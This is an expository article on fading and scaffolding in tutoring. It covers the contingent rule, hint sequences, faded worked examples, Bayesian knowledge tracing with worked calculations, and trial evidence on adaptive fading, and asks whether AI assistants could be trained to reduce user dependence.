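# Fading assistance: can methods from tutoring keep users from becoming dependent on AI assistants?

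## What is fading, and why apply it to AI assistants?

Fading is a teaching method in which a tutor gradually withdraws help as the learner becomes more competent. The idea comes from 1970s studies of adults helping small children, and education researchers later applied it to classrooms and teaching software. By default, general-purpose AI assistants give as much help on the hundredth request as on the first. Applying fading to them raises questions about both the psychology of tutoring and the training of AI systems, including whether assistants could withdraw help as users improve and whether developers could reward them for what a user can later do alone.

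Suppose an analyst in a firm's sales department needs a list every Monday of the customers who ordered in the past week and how much each of them spent. To get it from the database, someone has to write a query in SQL, the standard language for this, that states which tables to read, how to match customers with orders, which dates to keep and what to add up. The analyst does not know SQL, so she asks an AI assistant to write the query, then pastes it in and runs it. The next Monday she wants the same list split by region, and asks again. After a year she has about fifty correct lists but still cannot write the query herself.

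Suppose she had instead used an assistant that gives less help each time. In the first week it writes the whole query and explains every line. In the third it leaves the date condition for her to fill in. By the sixth she matches the two tables herself and gets a hint if her attempt fails, and by the tenth she writes everything and the assistant only checks it. Her Monday work takes longer this way, especially early on, and some of her attempts return nonsense before she gets the list.

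The lists are correct in both cases, so her assisted performance (how well she does the task while help is available) is the same. Her unaided performance (how well she does such a task without help) is close to nil with the first assistant and good with the second. The example assumes that she learns, which would have to be tested with real people, and that she wants to learn. Guzdial (1999), in *Supporting Learners as Users*, observed that designers build software around the user's task, such as formatting a text or balancing an account, and that a learner's goal is sometimes different. An analyst who only wants the list will find the second assistant a nuisance.

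### Scaffolding and the zone of proximal development

Help that fades is called "scaffolding". Wood, Bruner and Ross (1976), in *The role of tutoring in problem solving*, described a tutor and a child working on a wooden pyramid puzzle, and used the word for the process that lets a child or novice achieve something "beyond his unassisted efforts". Pea (2004), in *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts*, sorts the tutor's methods into two groups. Some narrow the task and draw the learner's attention to the features that matter, while others model the task by showing a more advanced solution. The analyst's second assistant does the first when it fixes everything in the query except the dates, and the second when it displays a finished query with a comment on each line. Both kinds of help are temporary. Pea remarks that it would seem strange for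 a parent to keep structuring an activity that the child could already manage.

How much help a learner can use depends on their zone of proximal development, which the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky defined as the distance between the level a child reaches when solving problems alone and the higher level the same child reaches with guidance from an adult or more able peers. Children who perform equally well alone can have different zones, and Vygotsky thought the upper level was more relevant to teaching than the lower. For example, two analysts might both be unable to write the Monday query. When told which column links the customers to the orders, one finishes the query and the other is still lost. A test of what they could do alone would not have shown this difference.

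The upper level of Vygotsky's zone of proximal development measures the problem solving that children can do themselves under guidance. If an AI assistant writes an analyst's entire query, the quality of the resulting list reflects the assistant's ability and doesn't show what the analyst could do with a hint. An analyst can therefore perform very well with the assistant and still have a narrow zone of proximal development.

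A later review, *Scaffolding in teacher-student interaction* (Van de Pol, Volman and Beishuizen, 2010), tightened the definition. It covered a decade of research and identified three key characteristics: contingency (fitting the help to what the learner currently understands), fading, and transfer of responsibility to the learner. Each depends on the others. Without contingency, fading follows a fixed schedule, and the assistant stops supplying the analyst's date condition in week three whether or not she has understood it. Help can also shrink without any transfer of responsibility, as when the analyst writes the query herself but the assistant still decides what she should try next and whether the result is right.

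An ordinary chatbot already has the first characteristic in part, since it adjusts its answer when the user reports being confused. In *Agentic AI and Pedagogical Best Practice*, Woollaston, Flanagan and colleagues (2026) argue that the problem lies with the second, because generative AI supports the learner implicitly, through its back-and-forth, which makes it hard to tell when and how to withdraw the support. They add that human teachers have the same difficulty.

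The idea of fading is older than the word, which Pea traces to a 1989 chapter by Collins, Brown and Newman. In that chapter, a master participates less once the learner has a grasp of the target skill, offering only limited hints and feedback. Pea considers fading an intrinsic part of scaffolding. He would call support that never fades "distributed intelligence", and he puts much computer-supported work in that category. But the review chapter *Scaffolding* lists as a current debate whether scaffolding must rest on fading and on continual assessment of the learner. The debate is partly about terminology, and the practical question is whether the help goes away.

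### Performance during practice and lasting learning

Psychologists have long had reasons to distrust judgements like rating the two assistants by how well the analyst's Mondays go. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines learning as the relatively permanent changes in behaviour or knowledge that support long-term retention and transfer, which is the use of a skill in settings other than the one in which a person practised it. It defines performance as what an observer can measure during practice or immediately after it. Performance fluctuates and is often an unreliable index of learning.

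A test given straight after studying may not show how much students will remember later. In one experiment, high-school students studied pairs of French and English words, some for thirty minutes on a single day and others for ten minutes on each of three days. The groups did almost equally well on a test straight afterwards, but a week later, those who had spread out their study recalled more pairs.

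In other experiments, the early measure ranks the methods in the wrong order. Rohrer and Taylor had participants learn to find the volumes of four kinds of solid. One group worked through four problems on one shape before moving to the next, while the other group did the same problems in a mixed order. The first group solved more problems during practice, but the second group did better one week later. Baddeley and Longman found something similar in a study commissioned by the British Postal Service on how postal workers should learn to type new postcodes. Workers who packed their practice into fewer days reached a given level of skill in less calendar time but retained it less well.

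These experiments varied the schedule of practice, not the amount of help, so they are not evidence that fading works. But they do show that learners can perform worse during practice with a method and still learn more from it. Anyone defending the second assistant has to claim the same about the analyst's slow Mondays. Asking her which assistant teaches her more is not a reliable test, because Soderstrom and Bjork report that learners tend to treat their performance during practice as a sign of how much they are learning, and sometimes prefer conditions that teach them less for that reason.

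*Partners in Cognition* (Salomon, Perkins and Globerson, 1991) draws a second distinction, between effects with a technology, which people achieve while working with it, and effects of the technology, which show when they work without it. It describes the latter as a "cognitive residue". Salomon's earlier *Cognitive Effects With and Of Computer Technology* had asked that such residues be durable and generalizable. The analyst's fifty lists are effects with her assistant, while any SQL she remembers from making them would be an effect of it. On this account, both kinds of effect depend on the user's mindful engagement, but the analyst could produce a good list with hardly any by pasting in a finished query.

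The two distinctions overlap but are not the same. If the analyst closes the assistant and writes a query five minutes after it has explained one, she is working without help, but the result is still performance in Soderstrom and Bjork's sense, because she may forget how to do it within days. Good evidence that she has learned would have to come from work she does without help after some time has passed.

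### Why a reward at the end of a conversation misses next month

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous quantity of writing. Much of its later behaviour as an AI assistant comes from reinforcement learning. The model produces several answers to the same request, and a grader gives each one a numerical score, called the reward. The grader may be a person, a second model that imitates people's choices between answers, or a program that runs the query and compares the output with a known correct list. The training program then adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Over many rounds, the model comes to produce whatever kind of answer gets higher rewards.

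The most obvious choice is a task-completion reward, which grades the quality of the finished task, whoever did it. Suppose, for illustration, that a correct list earns 1 and anything else earns 0. The full query earns 1 immediately. The teaching answer, a query with the date condition left blank, does not run, so it earns 0 if the grader scores only that first answer. If the grader waits until the analyst has filled in the blank, both answers earn 1, but the teaching answer takes longer. This reward never favours teaching, and any small penalty for length or delay counts against it.

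A better scale would not solve this problem, because when the grader assigns the number, nobody can yet observe whether the analyst will be able to write the query next month. Two conversations that look alike get the same reward even if only one leaves her able to work alone, so training cannot favour that one. Later skill can influence the reward only through something visible in the conversation that tends to accompany it, such as clear explanations. Giving credit for clear explanations is reasonable to try, but it rewards answers that look instructive, and the maths problems above show how much appearances at the end of a session can mislead. A reward based on the user's own rating would also reproduce the user's misjudgement.

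Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, compare AI assistants with a mentor. When a student keeps bringing coding problems, the mentor eventually notices that the student is learning to rely on help instead of learning to code, and says so. The researchers describe current assistants as short-sighted collaborators because developers optimise them to give instant and complete responses. Their randomised experiments found that people who lost AI help did worse afterwards than people who had never had it. They want the field to optimise also for what people can do without AI.

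Their mentor can object because he sees the same student repeatedly and can compare one visit with the last. A grader that scores single conversations cannot make that comparison. A longer memory would give an assistant earlier conversations to compare, but would not by itself change the reward. To change it, a developer would need an independence reward, which is based on the user's unaided performance or its growth. To calculate it, someone would have to wait, test the analyst without help, and work out which of her many conversations deserved the credit. Woollaston and colleagues, writing about teaching, similarly call for systems that can tell "temporary task completion" from long-term mastery. Their design proposal is not based on a trial of such a system.

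### Two kinds of dependence

Dependence here means needing an assistant for tasks one could otherwise do, or could have learned to do, alone. It differs from trusting an assistant too much. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) uses "overreliance" for single failures of judgement, such as accepting a wrong answer, and "overdependence" for a pattern in which extended use of AI for tasks people could do themselves replaces their own judgement and learning. Either can occur without the other. The analyst, for example, may be wholly dependent on the assistant even though every query it gave her was correct.

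The definition covers people who never acquired a skill, like the analyst, and people whose skill has declined. A colleague of hers might have written SQL for ten years, started handing his queries to the assistant last spring, and now struggle with one he used to write in two minutes. The two may type identical requests and receive identical code. His case is usually called deskilling. Ibrahim and colleagues worry less about the loss of a narrow skill for which a reliable tool exists, such as mental arithmetic, than about a broad decline across connected abilities such as reasoning, writing and judgement.

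Tutors developed fading for people like the analyst. The child at the pyramid puzzle could not build it at first, so the tutor gave a good deal of help and withdrew it as the child's competence rose. The colleague's unaided performance was already high when he first opened the assistant, so there was no such rise to follow. A rule that fits help to competence would have offered him almost nothing on the first day, though he was asking to save time and not because he was stuck. He needs periodic practice for as long as he wants to keep his skill, rather than a course of lessons that ends. The right outcome for the analyst is better unaided performance, while for the colleague it is maintaining the performance he already has, and an independence reward that counted only growth would give no credit for that.

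## How do tutors and tutoring systems decide when to withdraw help?

To fit help to a learner's competence, a tutor has to estimate it, and the only evidence is what the learner does. The simplest methods check whether the last attempt succeeded, while more elaborate ones keep a running estimate for each skill. Researchers developed most of these methods for school mathematics, where a problem divides into steps and a program can check each step.

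### The contingent rule

Under the contingent rule, a tutor gives more help after a failure and less after a success. The rule comes from studies of face-to-face tutoring, including one by Wood, Wood and Middleton (1978). Wood and Wood (1999), in *Help seeking, learning and contingent tutoring*, describe the steps. When the learner seems to be in trouble, the tutor offers help at once. If that does not work, the tutor gives a more explicit instruction, and after about three such cues gives the answer or demonstrates the next step. Each time the learner succeeds, the tutor helps less, until the tutor does little more than confirm correct answers. If the learner has just needed a lot of help with one problem, the tutor may offer a little unrequested help with the next.

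Nobody has to plan the fading, because help falls to almost nothing as a learner keeps succeeding and returns if the learner starts to struggle. Human tutors find this hard to keep up, and Wood and Wood call the ideas "deceptively simple to state". VanLehn et al. (2007) summarise a 1975 experiment by Wood and Middleton in which tutors helped young children assemble a puzzle. The children gained most with tutors who gave just enough information for the child to move forward. Three tutors did little except show the child the whole assembly and ask the child to repeat it, an approach that Wood and Middleton called "disastrous".

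Wood and Wood built the rule into QUADRATIC, a program that teaches 14- and 15-year-olds to expand expressions such as (x + n)². It has five levels of help, from automatic feedback on whether a move was right to a demonstration of the next step. If a pupil gets a level 3 hint and then makes a correct move, her next hint is at level 2. If she asks for more help instead, she gets level 4.

A human tutor can also see the pupil's face and hear what she mutters, while a program receives only her actions. A pupil who types nothing for a minute may be thinking, confused or resting. Wood and Wood considered having the program step in after a fixed time, but judged that such help would seldom suit the pupil's state of mind, so they left pupils to ask for help. This choice mainly disadvantages weaker pupils, who are often less aware that they need help or more reluctant to request it. Among the 20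 pupils in their study who knew the least algebra beforehand, those who asked for more help tended to learn more, though this is a correlation in a small group.

The rule adjusts help based only on the pupil's most recent performance, so a lucky guess reduces help as much as real understanding does. The level of help also carries over from one kind of step to another, even though the pupil may never have seen the new kind.

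### Hint sequences

Many tutoring programs store a series of hints for each step, ordered from vague to explicit. The best-known examples are the Cognitive Tutors, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have developed since the early 1980s to teach programming and mathematics. Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto (2000), in *Modeling Student Knowledge*, describe three levels of hint in these tutors. For the equation 2x = 12, they might run as follows:

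- A reminder of the goal: "You need to get x on its own."
- A general method: "Divide both sides by the number that multiplies x."
- The exact action: "Divide both sides by 2."

The student reads one hint at a time. According to LearnLab's *Hint sequence*, one button shows the next hint and another returns her to the problem. The final hint, called the "bottom-out hint", usually reveals the step.

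QUADRATIC carries the level of help over from one step to the next, but many other programs return to the vaguest hint at every new step. In those programs, help fades only because a competent student stops asking for it. The bottom-out hint is always a few clicks away, and some students click straight through to it without trying the step. Others make repeated errors and never ask for help. Wood and Wood discuss these habits as "abusing" and "refusing" help. To discourage abuse, some designers deduct points for each request or delay the bottom-out hint. To help students who refuse it, a program must be able to tell when to offer help unasked. In *Extending the Hint Factory for the Assistance Dilemma*, Maniktala, Cody and colleagues (2020) used data from students' work to predict when to do this in propositional logic exercises.

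When the sales analyst asks a general-purpose assistant for a query, its first reply is normally the bottom-out hint.

### Faded worked examples

A worked example is a problem printed with its full solution, so it gives all the help at the start, whereas a hint sequence starts with little help and adds more. Renkl (2023), in *Using Worked Examples for Ill-Structured Learning Content*, describes the "worked example effect", in which people beginning to learn a skill learn it better by studying examples than by solving problems. Researchers first established the effect for well-structured content, such as probability problems.

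In *Does learning from worked-out examples improve tutored problem solving?*, Renkl, Schwonke and colleagues explain why to start with worked examples. A beginner who does not have to search for the solution has more attention for working out why each step is correct. As she learns, the printed steps become redundant, so the teacher leaves more of them blank, until every step is blank and the student is solving ordinary problems. Renkl and Atkinson developed this into a general model of learning from examples.

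The table gives an invented set of four problems, with one more blank each time.

| Problem | Expand the bracket | Subtract the constant | Divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3(x + 2) = 21 | 3x + 6 = 21 | 3x = 15 | x = 5 |
| 2(x + 5) = 24 | 2x + 10 = 24 | 2x = 14 | ______ |
| 4(x + 1) = 28 | 4x + 4 = 28 | ______ | ______ |
| 5(x + 3) = 40 | ______ | ______ | ______ |

In the second problem, the student reads two correct steps and only has to write x = 7. In the third she writes both 4x = 24 and x = 6, and in the fourth she does everything. This order is called "backward fading" because the blanks spread from the last step towards the first. A teacher could also blank the first step first, but the student would then have to start each problem by working out a step herself.

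The person who writes the lesson makes all these decisions before any student starts, so a student who could not do the division in the second problem still faces two blanks in the third. The procedure also requires a task whose steps can be listed and left out. An SQL query has such steps, but a reply to an angry customer has no fixed sequence of them. Renkl's chapter concerns worked examples for this kind of ill-structured content.

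### Knowledge tracing

A tutor needs to estimate what a student knows in order to leave a step blank only when she is ready to fill it in. A record of her actions can provide a fairly good estimate. In Wood and Wood's study, three measures from the program's log (time per action, number of errors and number of help requests) together accounted for 63% of the variation in the pupils' scores on an earlier algebra test.

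Corbett and Anderson (1994), in *Knowledge tracing*, introduced a method that updates an estimate for each skill after each answer. It treats a skill as a set of small rules. One example from Corbett and colleagues is that if the goal is to solve for x and the equation has the form ax = b, then the student should divide both sides by a. The method assumes that a student has either learned a rule or not learned it, with nothing in between. It uses four probabilities:

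- P(L) is the probability that the student has learned the rule. Its starting value is the prior mastery.
- T, the learning rate, is the probability that a student who has not learned the rule will learn it at one opportunity to use it.
- S, the slip, is the probability that a student who has learned the rule makes a mistake anyway.
- G, the guess, is the probability that a student who has not learned the rule gets the step right.

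Each update has two stages. The program first revises P(L) in the light of the answer, using Bayes' theorem. After a correct answer, the formula is:

P(L | correct) = P(L)(1 − S) / [P(L)(1 − S) + (1 − P(L))G]

The top line is the probability that the student knows the rule and gets the step right. The bottom line adds the probability that she does not know it and guesses right. After an error, the formula is:

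P(L | error) = P(L)S / [P(L)S + (1 − P(L))(1 − G)]

The program then allows for the chance that the student learned the rule while using it:

New P(L) = P(L | answer) + (1 − P(L | answer))T

Suppose prior mastery is 0.30, the learning rate 0.10, the slip 0.10 and the guess 0.20, and the student divides correctly without help. The numerator is 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27 and the denominator is 0.27 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.41, so the revised probability of mastery is 0.27 / 0.41 = 0.66. Adding the chance of learning gives 0.66 + 0.34 × 0.10 = 0.69. Two more correct answers have the following effect.

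| Unaided answer | Estimate before | Revised for the answer | With the chance of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, correct | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| 2, correct | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 3, correct | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Cognitive Tutors count a rule as mastered when its estimate reaches 0.95, so this student passes on her third answer. If she had got the third one wrong, her estimate would have dropped to 0.63, which is still twice the starting value because the formula allows for slips by students who know the rule. Two more correct answers would then have raised it to 0.90 and then 0.98. Under the contingent rule, the same error would have raised the help one level, whatever she had done before.

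When the estimate is 0.98, the model predicts a correct next answer with probability 0.98 × 0.90 + 0.02 × 0.20, or about 0.89. The prediction is lower than the estimate because she can slip on a step she knows how to do.

The result depends heavily on the parameters. If the student were choosing between two options, making the guess value 0.50, she would need six correct answers in a row to pass 0.95 instead of three. Corbett and colleagues estimate the four values for each rule in advance, from the answers of a representative group of students, and then adjust them for the individual. *KT Learning Lab 1*, a teaching guide to the method, explains that modellers usually limit the guess and slip values. Otherwise, a model can fit the data while breaking the assumption that students who know a skill generally get it right. Usually, only the first attempt at a step counts, and a request for help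 counts as an error. Without these rules, an answer copied from a bottom-out hint would raise the estimate as much as one the student worked out herself.

The model does not account for forgetting. Its estimate can fall when a student makes an error but not because time has passed, so a student who reaches 0.98 before the summer holiday still has 0.98 afterwards. The estimate therefore describes what she knows at the end of practice, and the experiments on spaced study showed that this can differ from what she remembers later.

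### Adaptive fading in the Cognitive Tutor

In the original Cognitive Tutors, the estimates determined which problems a student got and when she could move on. She kept working on a section until the estimate for every rule in it had reached 0.95, and she could ask for hints at any time. Salden, Aleven, Schwonke and Renkl combined these estimates with faded worked examples, so that each student's progress determined which steps the tutor left blank.

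They used the geometry version of the tutor, in which the student enters an answer for each step, such as the size of an angle, and the geometric principle that justifies it. According to Renkl and colleagues, the tutor at first filled in the answers but still required students to give the reasons. These reasons provide evidence of understanding before a student has solved anything, since someone who picks the right principle for a given answer probably understands the step. The fixed version then blanked the same answers in the same order for every student, while the adaptive version blanked answers according to each student's performance on both answers and reasons.

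To illustrate the difference with the algebra problems above, suppose the program blanks a step once the estimate for its rule passes 0.95, and a student's estimates are 0.60 for expanding brackets, 0.96 for subtracting and 0.98 for dividing (all invented numbers). Her next problem has the expansion printed and the other two steps blank. A classmate who expands brackets well but keeps dividing wrongly gets the division printed and the expansion blank. If either student later makes several errors on a blank step, the estimate for that rule falls and the program prints the step again in the next problem. A fixed order could not adapt to each student in this way, and the contingent rule could not give help on one step while withholding it on another.

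The threshold for leaving a step blank can be lower than the threshold for mastery. If a designer blanks steps at 0.70, the student attempts more steps and fails more of them, but the designer learns sooner whether the student can do a step alone.

### The assistance dilemma

All of these methods require the designer to set something, such as the number of hint levels, the order of the blanks or a threshold. The underlying problem is how to balance giving information against withholding it, which Koedinger and Aleven named the "assistance dilemma" in 2007. Giving information saves time and prevents fruitless guessing, but it can spare students the thinking they would have learned from. If the information is withheld, students have to think for themselves, but beginners may not know enough to make progress.

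LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma* places the question of when to withdraw help at the centre of the long debate between supporters of direct instruction and supporters of discovery learning. It argues that to settle the debate, research must identify the dimensions along which help varies and find the best setting on each for a given teaching goal and state of the student's knowledge, rather than try to show that one side is right.

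This is why the dilemma yields no general rule for how much help to give. The best amount depends on the student and the goal, and "amount" can mean several things, including how explicit a hint is, when it comes and how many steps are already done. In *Effects of different ratios of worked solution steps and problem solving opportunities*, Schwonke, Renkl and colleagues varied only the number of steps already done. They gave 125 high-school students a geometry lesson in one of five versions, which ranged from no worked steps and five to solve to four worked and one to solve. Even if one version clearly worked best, that result would apply only to that lesson and to students at about that level. The designer of an SQL course could not use it to decide how much of a query to show, or whether to replace a worked step with a good hint.

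The same choice arises with language models. Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues (2027), in *LLM Support for Mathematical Problem Posing*, asked 20 graduate students in computing to write mathematics problems about a given situation, such as nine friends shaking hands at a party, and then to revise them with help from GPT-4o. In one condition the model replied with two guiding questions, and in the other with two rewritten versions of the student's problem. The rewritten versions led to larger immediate gains in quality, while the questions led to longer revision. Sharmin and colleagues stress that these results do not show which condition taught the students more.

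### Language-model tutors and free conversation

Cohn, Rayala and colleagues have designed a tutor that adapts its help in conversation. Cohn, Rayala and colleagues, in *A Theory of Adaptive Scaffolding for LLM-Based Pedagogical Agents* (2026), call it Inquizzitor and tested it with 104 pupils aged 11 and 12 at a school in Nashville. The pupils were taking a three-week science course in which they redesigned their schoolyard to reduce the runoff of rainwater. Inquizzitor, which runs on GPT-4o, works in three steps:

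1. The pupil completes a short written task, for example stating how rainfall, absorption and runoff depend on one another. The language model quotes the relevant parts of the answer, compares them with the teachers' marking criteria and gives a score.
2. The pupil then discusses the result with the tutor. The model receives the score, its own reasoning about the score and the criteria, with instructions to help the pupil find gaps in her knowledge, encourage her and suggest what to do next.
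3. After each turn, the system adds the pupil's latest message to its evidence about her, and the next reply draws on it.

Inquizzitor keeps parts of the older methods. The score serves as a starting estimate of mastery, the tutor updates its assessment of the pupil after each message, and Cohn and colleagues intend the help to shrink as she gains confidence and meets her goals. But the decision about how much help to give is less explicit. A Cognitive Tutor compares its estimate of mastery with a threshold of 0.95, whereas Inquizzitor's designers put the evidence and instructions into a prompt and leave the amount of help to the language model.

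In a Cognitive Tutor, as Corbett and colleagues describe it, the student clicks on a worksheet cell, which identifies the goal she is working on. The program generates every action that its rules allow for that goal and checks whether hers is among them. If so, it records which rule she used. Each log entry shows the skill, whether she applied it correctly and whether she asked for a hint first.

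A tutor has more to interpret in a chat message than in a worksheet cell. Suppose a pupil types, "so if it rains more than the ground can take, the rest runs off?" The tutor has to infer that the sentence is about the limit on absorption and that it is correct, judge whether the question mark expresses doubt, and check whether the pupil worked this out or is repeating what the tutor told her two messages earlier. Some messages aren't evidence of what a pupil understands about science. Pupils asked Inquizzitor to name basketball players, pressed it to change their scores, and disguised off-topic requests in the vocabulary of the course.

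Cohn and colleagues' results suggest that marking a pupil's written answer is easier than fitting help to the pupil's level. On 50 answers per task set aside for testing, the model's scores agreed closely with those of human markers, with a weighted kappa of 0.91 to 0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement. A second language model, whose judgements the researchers checked against their own on a sample, rated the tutor's opening reply in each conversation. It rated 59% to 66% of these replies as suited to the pupil's level, depending on the task. It rated 30% as clearly unsuited on the first task, 20% on the second and 5% on the third. The researchers did not measure whether help declined over time, and they ran no randomised trial of learning.

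A general-purpose assistant usually lacks the written task and marking criteria that Inquizzitor starts with. If the analyst fills in the missing date condition and types "that worked, thanks", the assistant cannot tell whether she wrote the condition herself, copied it from last week's query or got it from a colleague. Knowledge tracing can quantify how weak her message is as evidence that she knows the rule. If she had an 80% chance of getting a working query without knowing it, and the other values stayed the same, her success would raise the estimated probability that she knows it from 0.30 to only 0.33, before any allowance for learning. By comparison, the student's unaided division raised the estimate to 0.66.

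## Does fading help people learn?

What an experiment shows about fading depends on the comparison group. If people whose help fades learn more than people who never had any, the help was useful, but it might have been just as useful without fading. To find out whether withdrawing help matters, researchers need a group that keeps it throughout. To find out whether a tutor should adjust fading to each learner, they need to compare adaptive fading with fading on a fixed schedule.

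A trial could compare the analyst's second assistant with a textbook and no assistant, with her first assistant, or with one that leaves out the date condition in week three regardless of what she has done so far. The comparison between fading and constant help matters most for deciding whether to change today's assistants, but the main trials in education mostly make other comparisons.

### Faded worked examples

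A simple way to combine examples with practice is to alternate them. The student studies a complete solution, solves a similar problem alone, then studies another complete solution. This works well for beginners, but Renkl, Atkinson and Maier objected in *From Studying Examples to Solving Problems* that it is static, because the student keeps switching between full help and none. In a field experiment and a laboratory experiment, they found that fading led to better results than alternation on new problems that resembled the practice problems.

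Alternation and fading can give the same amount of help. Over four three-step problems, alternation shows the learner three steps, none, three and none, while fading shows three, two, one and none, so both show six of the twelve steps. Comparing them in such a case tests the order in which help is removed, but provides little evidence about learners who always get all the steps.

*Transitioning From Studying Examples to Solving Problems* (Atkinson, Renkl and Merrill, 2003) combined fading with prompts that asked learners to explain the printed steps to themselves. In two experiments, the combination had medium to large effects on near transfer (new problems like the practised ones) and far transfer (problems that need the same principles in an unfamiliar form), and it took no extra time. The prompts might help without fading, so the result is stronger evidence for the combination than for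 fading alone.

A further objection concerns the control groups. Worked examples might look good only because the students in the other group had to solve problems with no support. Schwonke, Renkl and colleagues, in *The worked-example effect*, answered this by using a Cognitive Tutor as the comparison, so that the control group had hints and feedback on every step. The same research project ran several such trials in geometry. Every student in them had to give reasons for the steps, which removes the problem of the added prompts. Renkl and colleagues report these results for faded examples against the ordinary tutor:

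| Students | Learning | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 in Freiburg | No difference | Less with faded examples |
| 30 in Freiburg | Better conceptual understanding with faded examples, no difference in procedural skill | Less with faded examples |
| 45 in Pennsylvania | No difference | No difference |
| 62 in Pennsylvania | No difference | No difference |

The time savings at Freiburg were medium to large (correlations of 0.41 and 0.51 between the method and the time taken). The gain in conceptual understanding was smaller, at 0.33. It was statistically significant on a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that any difference will favour the new method, but would not have been on the usual two-sided test. Neither benefit appeared in Pennsylvania. When students already have a tutor that responds to every step, faded examples seem to speed up learning in some settings without making students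 learn much more.

The last trial in the table comes closest to comparing fading with no help. Some of its students used a stripped-down tutor that gave no hints and corrected their answers only after they had filled in every step. Faded examples did not detectably help these students either, but the trial divided 62 students among four groups, so it could have detected only a very large effect.

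A trial to compare fading with constant help began in 2009 and involved 151 students at three Pennsylvania high schools. One group would get the answers printed on every required problem, a second would have them fade out as students progressed, and a third would use the ordinary tutor. Renkl and colleagues list the trial as still in progress and give no results.

### Adaptive against fixed fading

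*Comparing Static Fading with Adaptive Fading to Independent Problem Solving* (Reisslein, Reisslein and Seeling, 2006) is the clearest test of adaptive fading. The study randomly assigned 65 pupils at a high school in Phoenix, with an average age of 14.6, to one of two versions of a computer lesson on electrical circuits. None had studied the topic before. Each problem asked for the total resistance of a parallel circuit and had three steps: find the current through each resistor, add the currents, and divide the battery's voltage by the sum. Pupils had twenty minutes and saw at most eight problems.

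In the fixed version, the first two problems were complete examples. The program then blanked one more step every two problems, starting with the last step, until pupils solved the seventh and eighth problems alone. In the adaptive version, only the first problem was a complete example, and the second had its last step blank. After that, a pupil who filled every blank correctly got one more blank in the next problem. If a pupil got a step wrong, the next problem showed that step and all the earlier ones worked out. For example, a pupil who failed the second step would next see the first two steps worked out and solve only the third.

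Afterwards, pupils solved six problems on paper without help. The adaptive group averaged 94.9 and the fixed group 86.8 on three problems with the same structure as the practice problems. The averages were 20.2 and 6.9 on the other three, which required the same principles in a different order. These differences are roughly 0.7 and 0.8 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual scores vary), which researchers usually call medium to large. The adaptive group also practised for about sixteen minutes, compared with eighteen for the fixed group, and saw fewer printed steps.

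On the familiar problems, adaptive fading helped only pupils with lower school grades, who scored 94.6 with it and 77.1 with fixed fading. Pupils with higher grades did equally well either way. Reisslein and colleagues suspect a ceiling effect, because these pupils were already close to full marks. On the harder problems, where nobody was close to full marks, they found no sign that the benefit depended on grades.

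There are two reasons for caution. The test came on the same day as the lesson, so although Reisslein and colleagues call the familiar problems a measure of "retention", the scores do not show what pupils remembered a week later. Also, a pupil who made no mistakes would solve a whole problem alone on her fourth attempt in the adaptive version, but not until her seventh in the fixed one. Some of the benefit may therefore come from starting to solve problems sooner, rather than from matching help to each pupil's answers. An experimenter could separate these explanations by giving each pupil in the fixed group the same sequence of blanks as a pupil in the adaptive group. Both groups would then get the same help, but only the adaptive group would get it in response to their own answers.

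The geometry project tested adaptive fading over longer periods. In one trial, 51 Pennsylvania students spent about five hours using the tutor in its ordinary form, with fixed fading or with adaptive fading. On a delayed test, which is better evidence of lasting learning than an immediate one, the adaptive group outperformed the ordinary tutor's group by 0.96 standard deviations, a large difference. But these two groups had only about 22 students in total, so by a standard calculation the true difference could plausibly be anything from 0.1 to 1.8 standard deviations.

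Adaptive fading also led to higher scores in a second trial, with 57 students in Freiburg, on both the regular test and a delayed one. The analysis compared the adaptive group with the other two groups combined, and the difference accounted for 8% to 9% of the variation in scores. That comparison cannot establish that adaptive fading is better than fixed fading. If both kinds of fading led to an average score of 70 and the ordinary tutor to 50, the adaptive group would still be ahead of the other two groups' combined average of 60.

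Neither of these results isolates the benefit of adapting. The circuits trial compared the two kinds of fading directly, but it lasted only one lesson. On this evidence, adaptive fading is the better choice where a program can judge each step, though the size of the benefit is uncertain. Researchers have since made the same comparison in drone racing.

### The expertise reversal effect

Help that aids novices can hinder people who already know the material, which is one reason to adapt help to the learner. Slava Kalyuga and colleagues studied this pattern, which they call the expertise reversal effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that beginners score 70 after studying worked examples and 50 after solving the problems themselves, while more advanced students score 80 after examples and 90 after solving problems. Compared with having everyone solve problems, giving everyone examples would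 raise the beginners' scores by 20 points and lower the advanced students' scores by 10.

The usual explanation comes from cognitive load theory, which is based on the limited amount of information people can hold in mind at once. A worked example frees a beginner's attention because she doesn't have to search for a solution. Someone who already has a method gains nothing from this, and has to use some of her attention to read the printed steps and reconcile them with her own approach. She also loses the practice that would have made her method faster and more reliable.

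On this account, constant help eventually hinders the learners it first helped, because beginners become advanced students during a course. When to withdraw it depends on how much a learner knows about the particular skill. The circuits trial could not test this, because all its pupils were beginners at circuits and differed only in their general school grades, which don't show how much a pupil knows about circuits.

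Kalyuga's account of the expertise reversal effect also covers only people who study the help they get. An assistant that explains every line of a query may slow down the analyst's colleague, who has ten years of SQL experience, and that would be an expertise reversal. If he pastes in the query without reading it, he has no redundant explanation to process and saves time. Any loss of skill would then come from lack of practice, a separate mechanism that needs its own evidence.

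### What the meta-analyses found

*Synthesizing Results From Empirical Research on Computer-Based Scaffolding in STEM Education* (Belland, Walker and colleagues, 2016) is a meta-analysis of 144 experimental studies with 333 measured outcomes. Pooling results from many studies can reveal effects that single trials are too small to show. The learners ranged from primary pupils to adults and were working on open-ended problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The meta-analysis expresses each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average scores in standard deviations, with a small correction for sample size.

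Belland and colleagues found that learners with computer-based scaffolding scored 0.46 standard deviations higher, on average, than learners without it. If scores follow the usual bell curve, the average learner with scaffolding did better than about 68% of those without it. The benefit did not differ significantly depending on whether the support changed over time or what rule governed the change. Faded help worked, but they found no evidence that it worked better than help that stayed the same.

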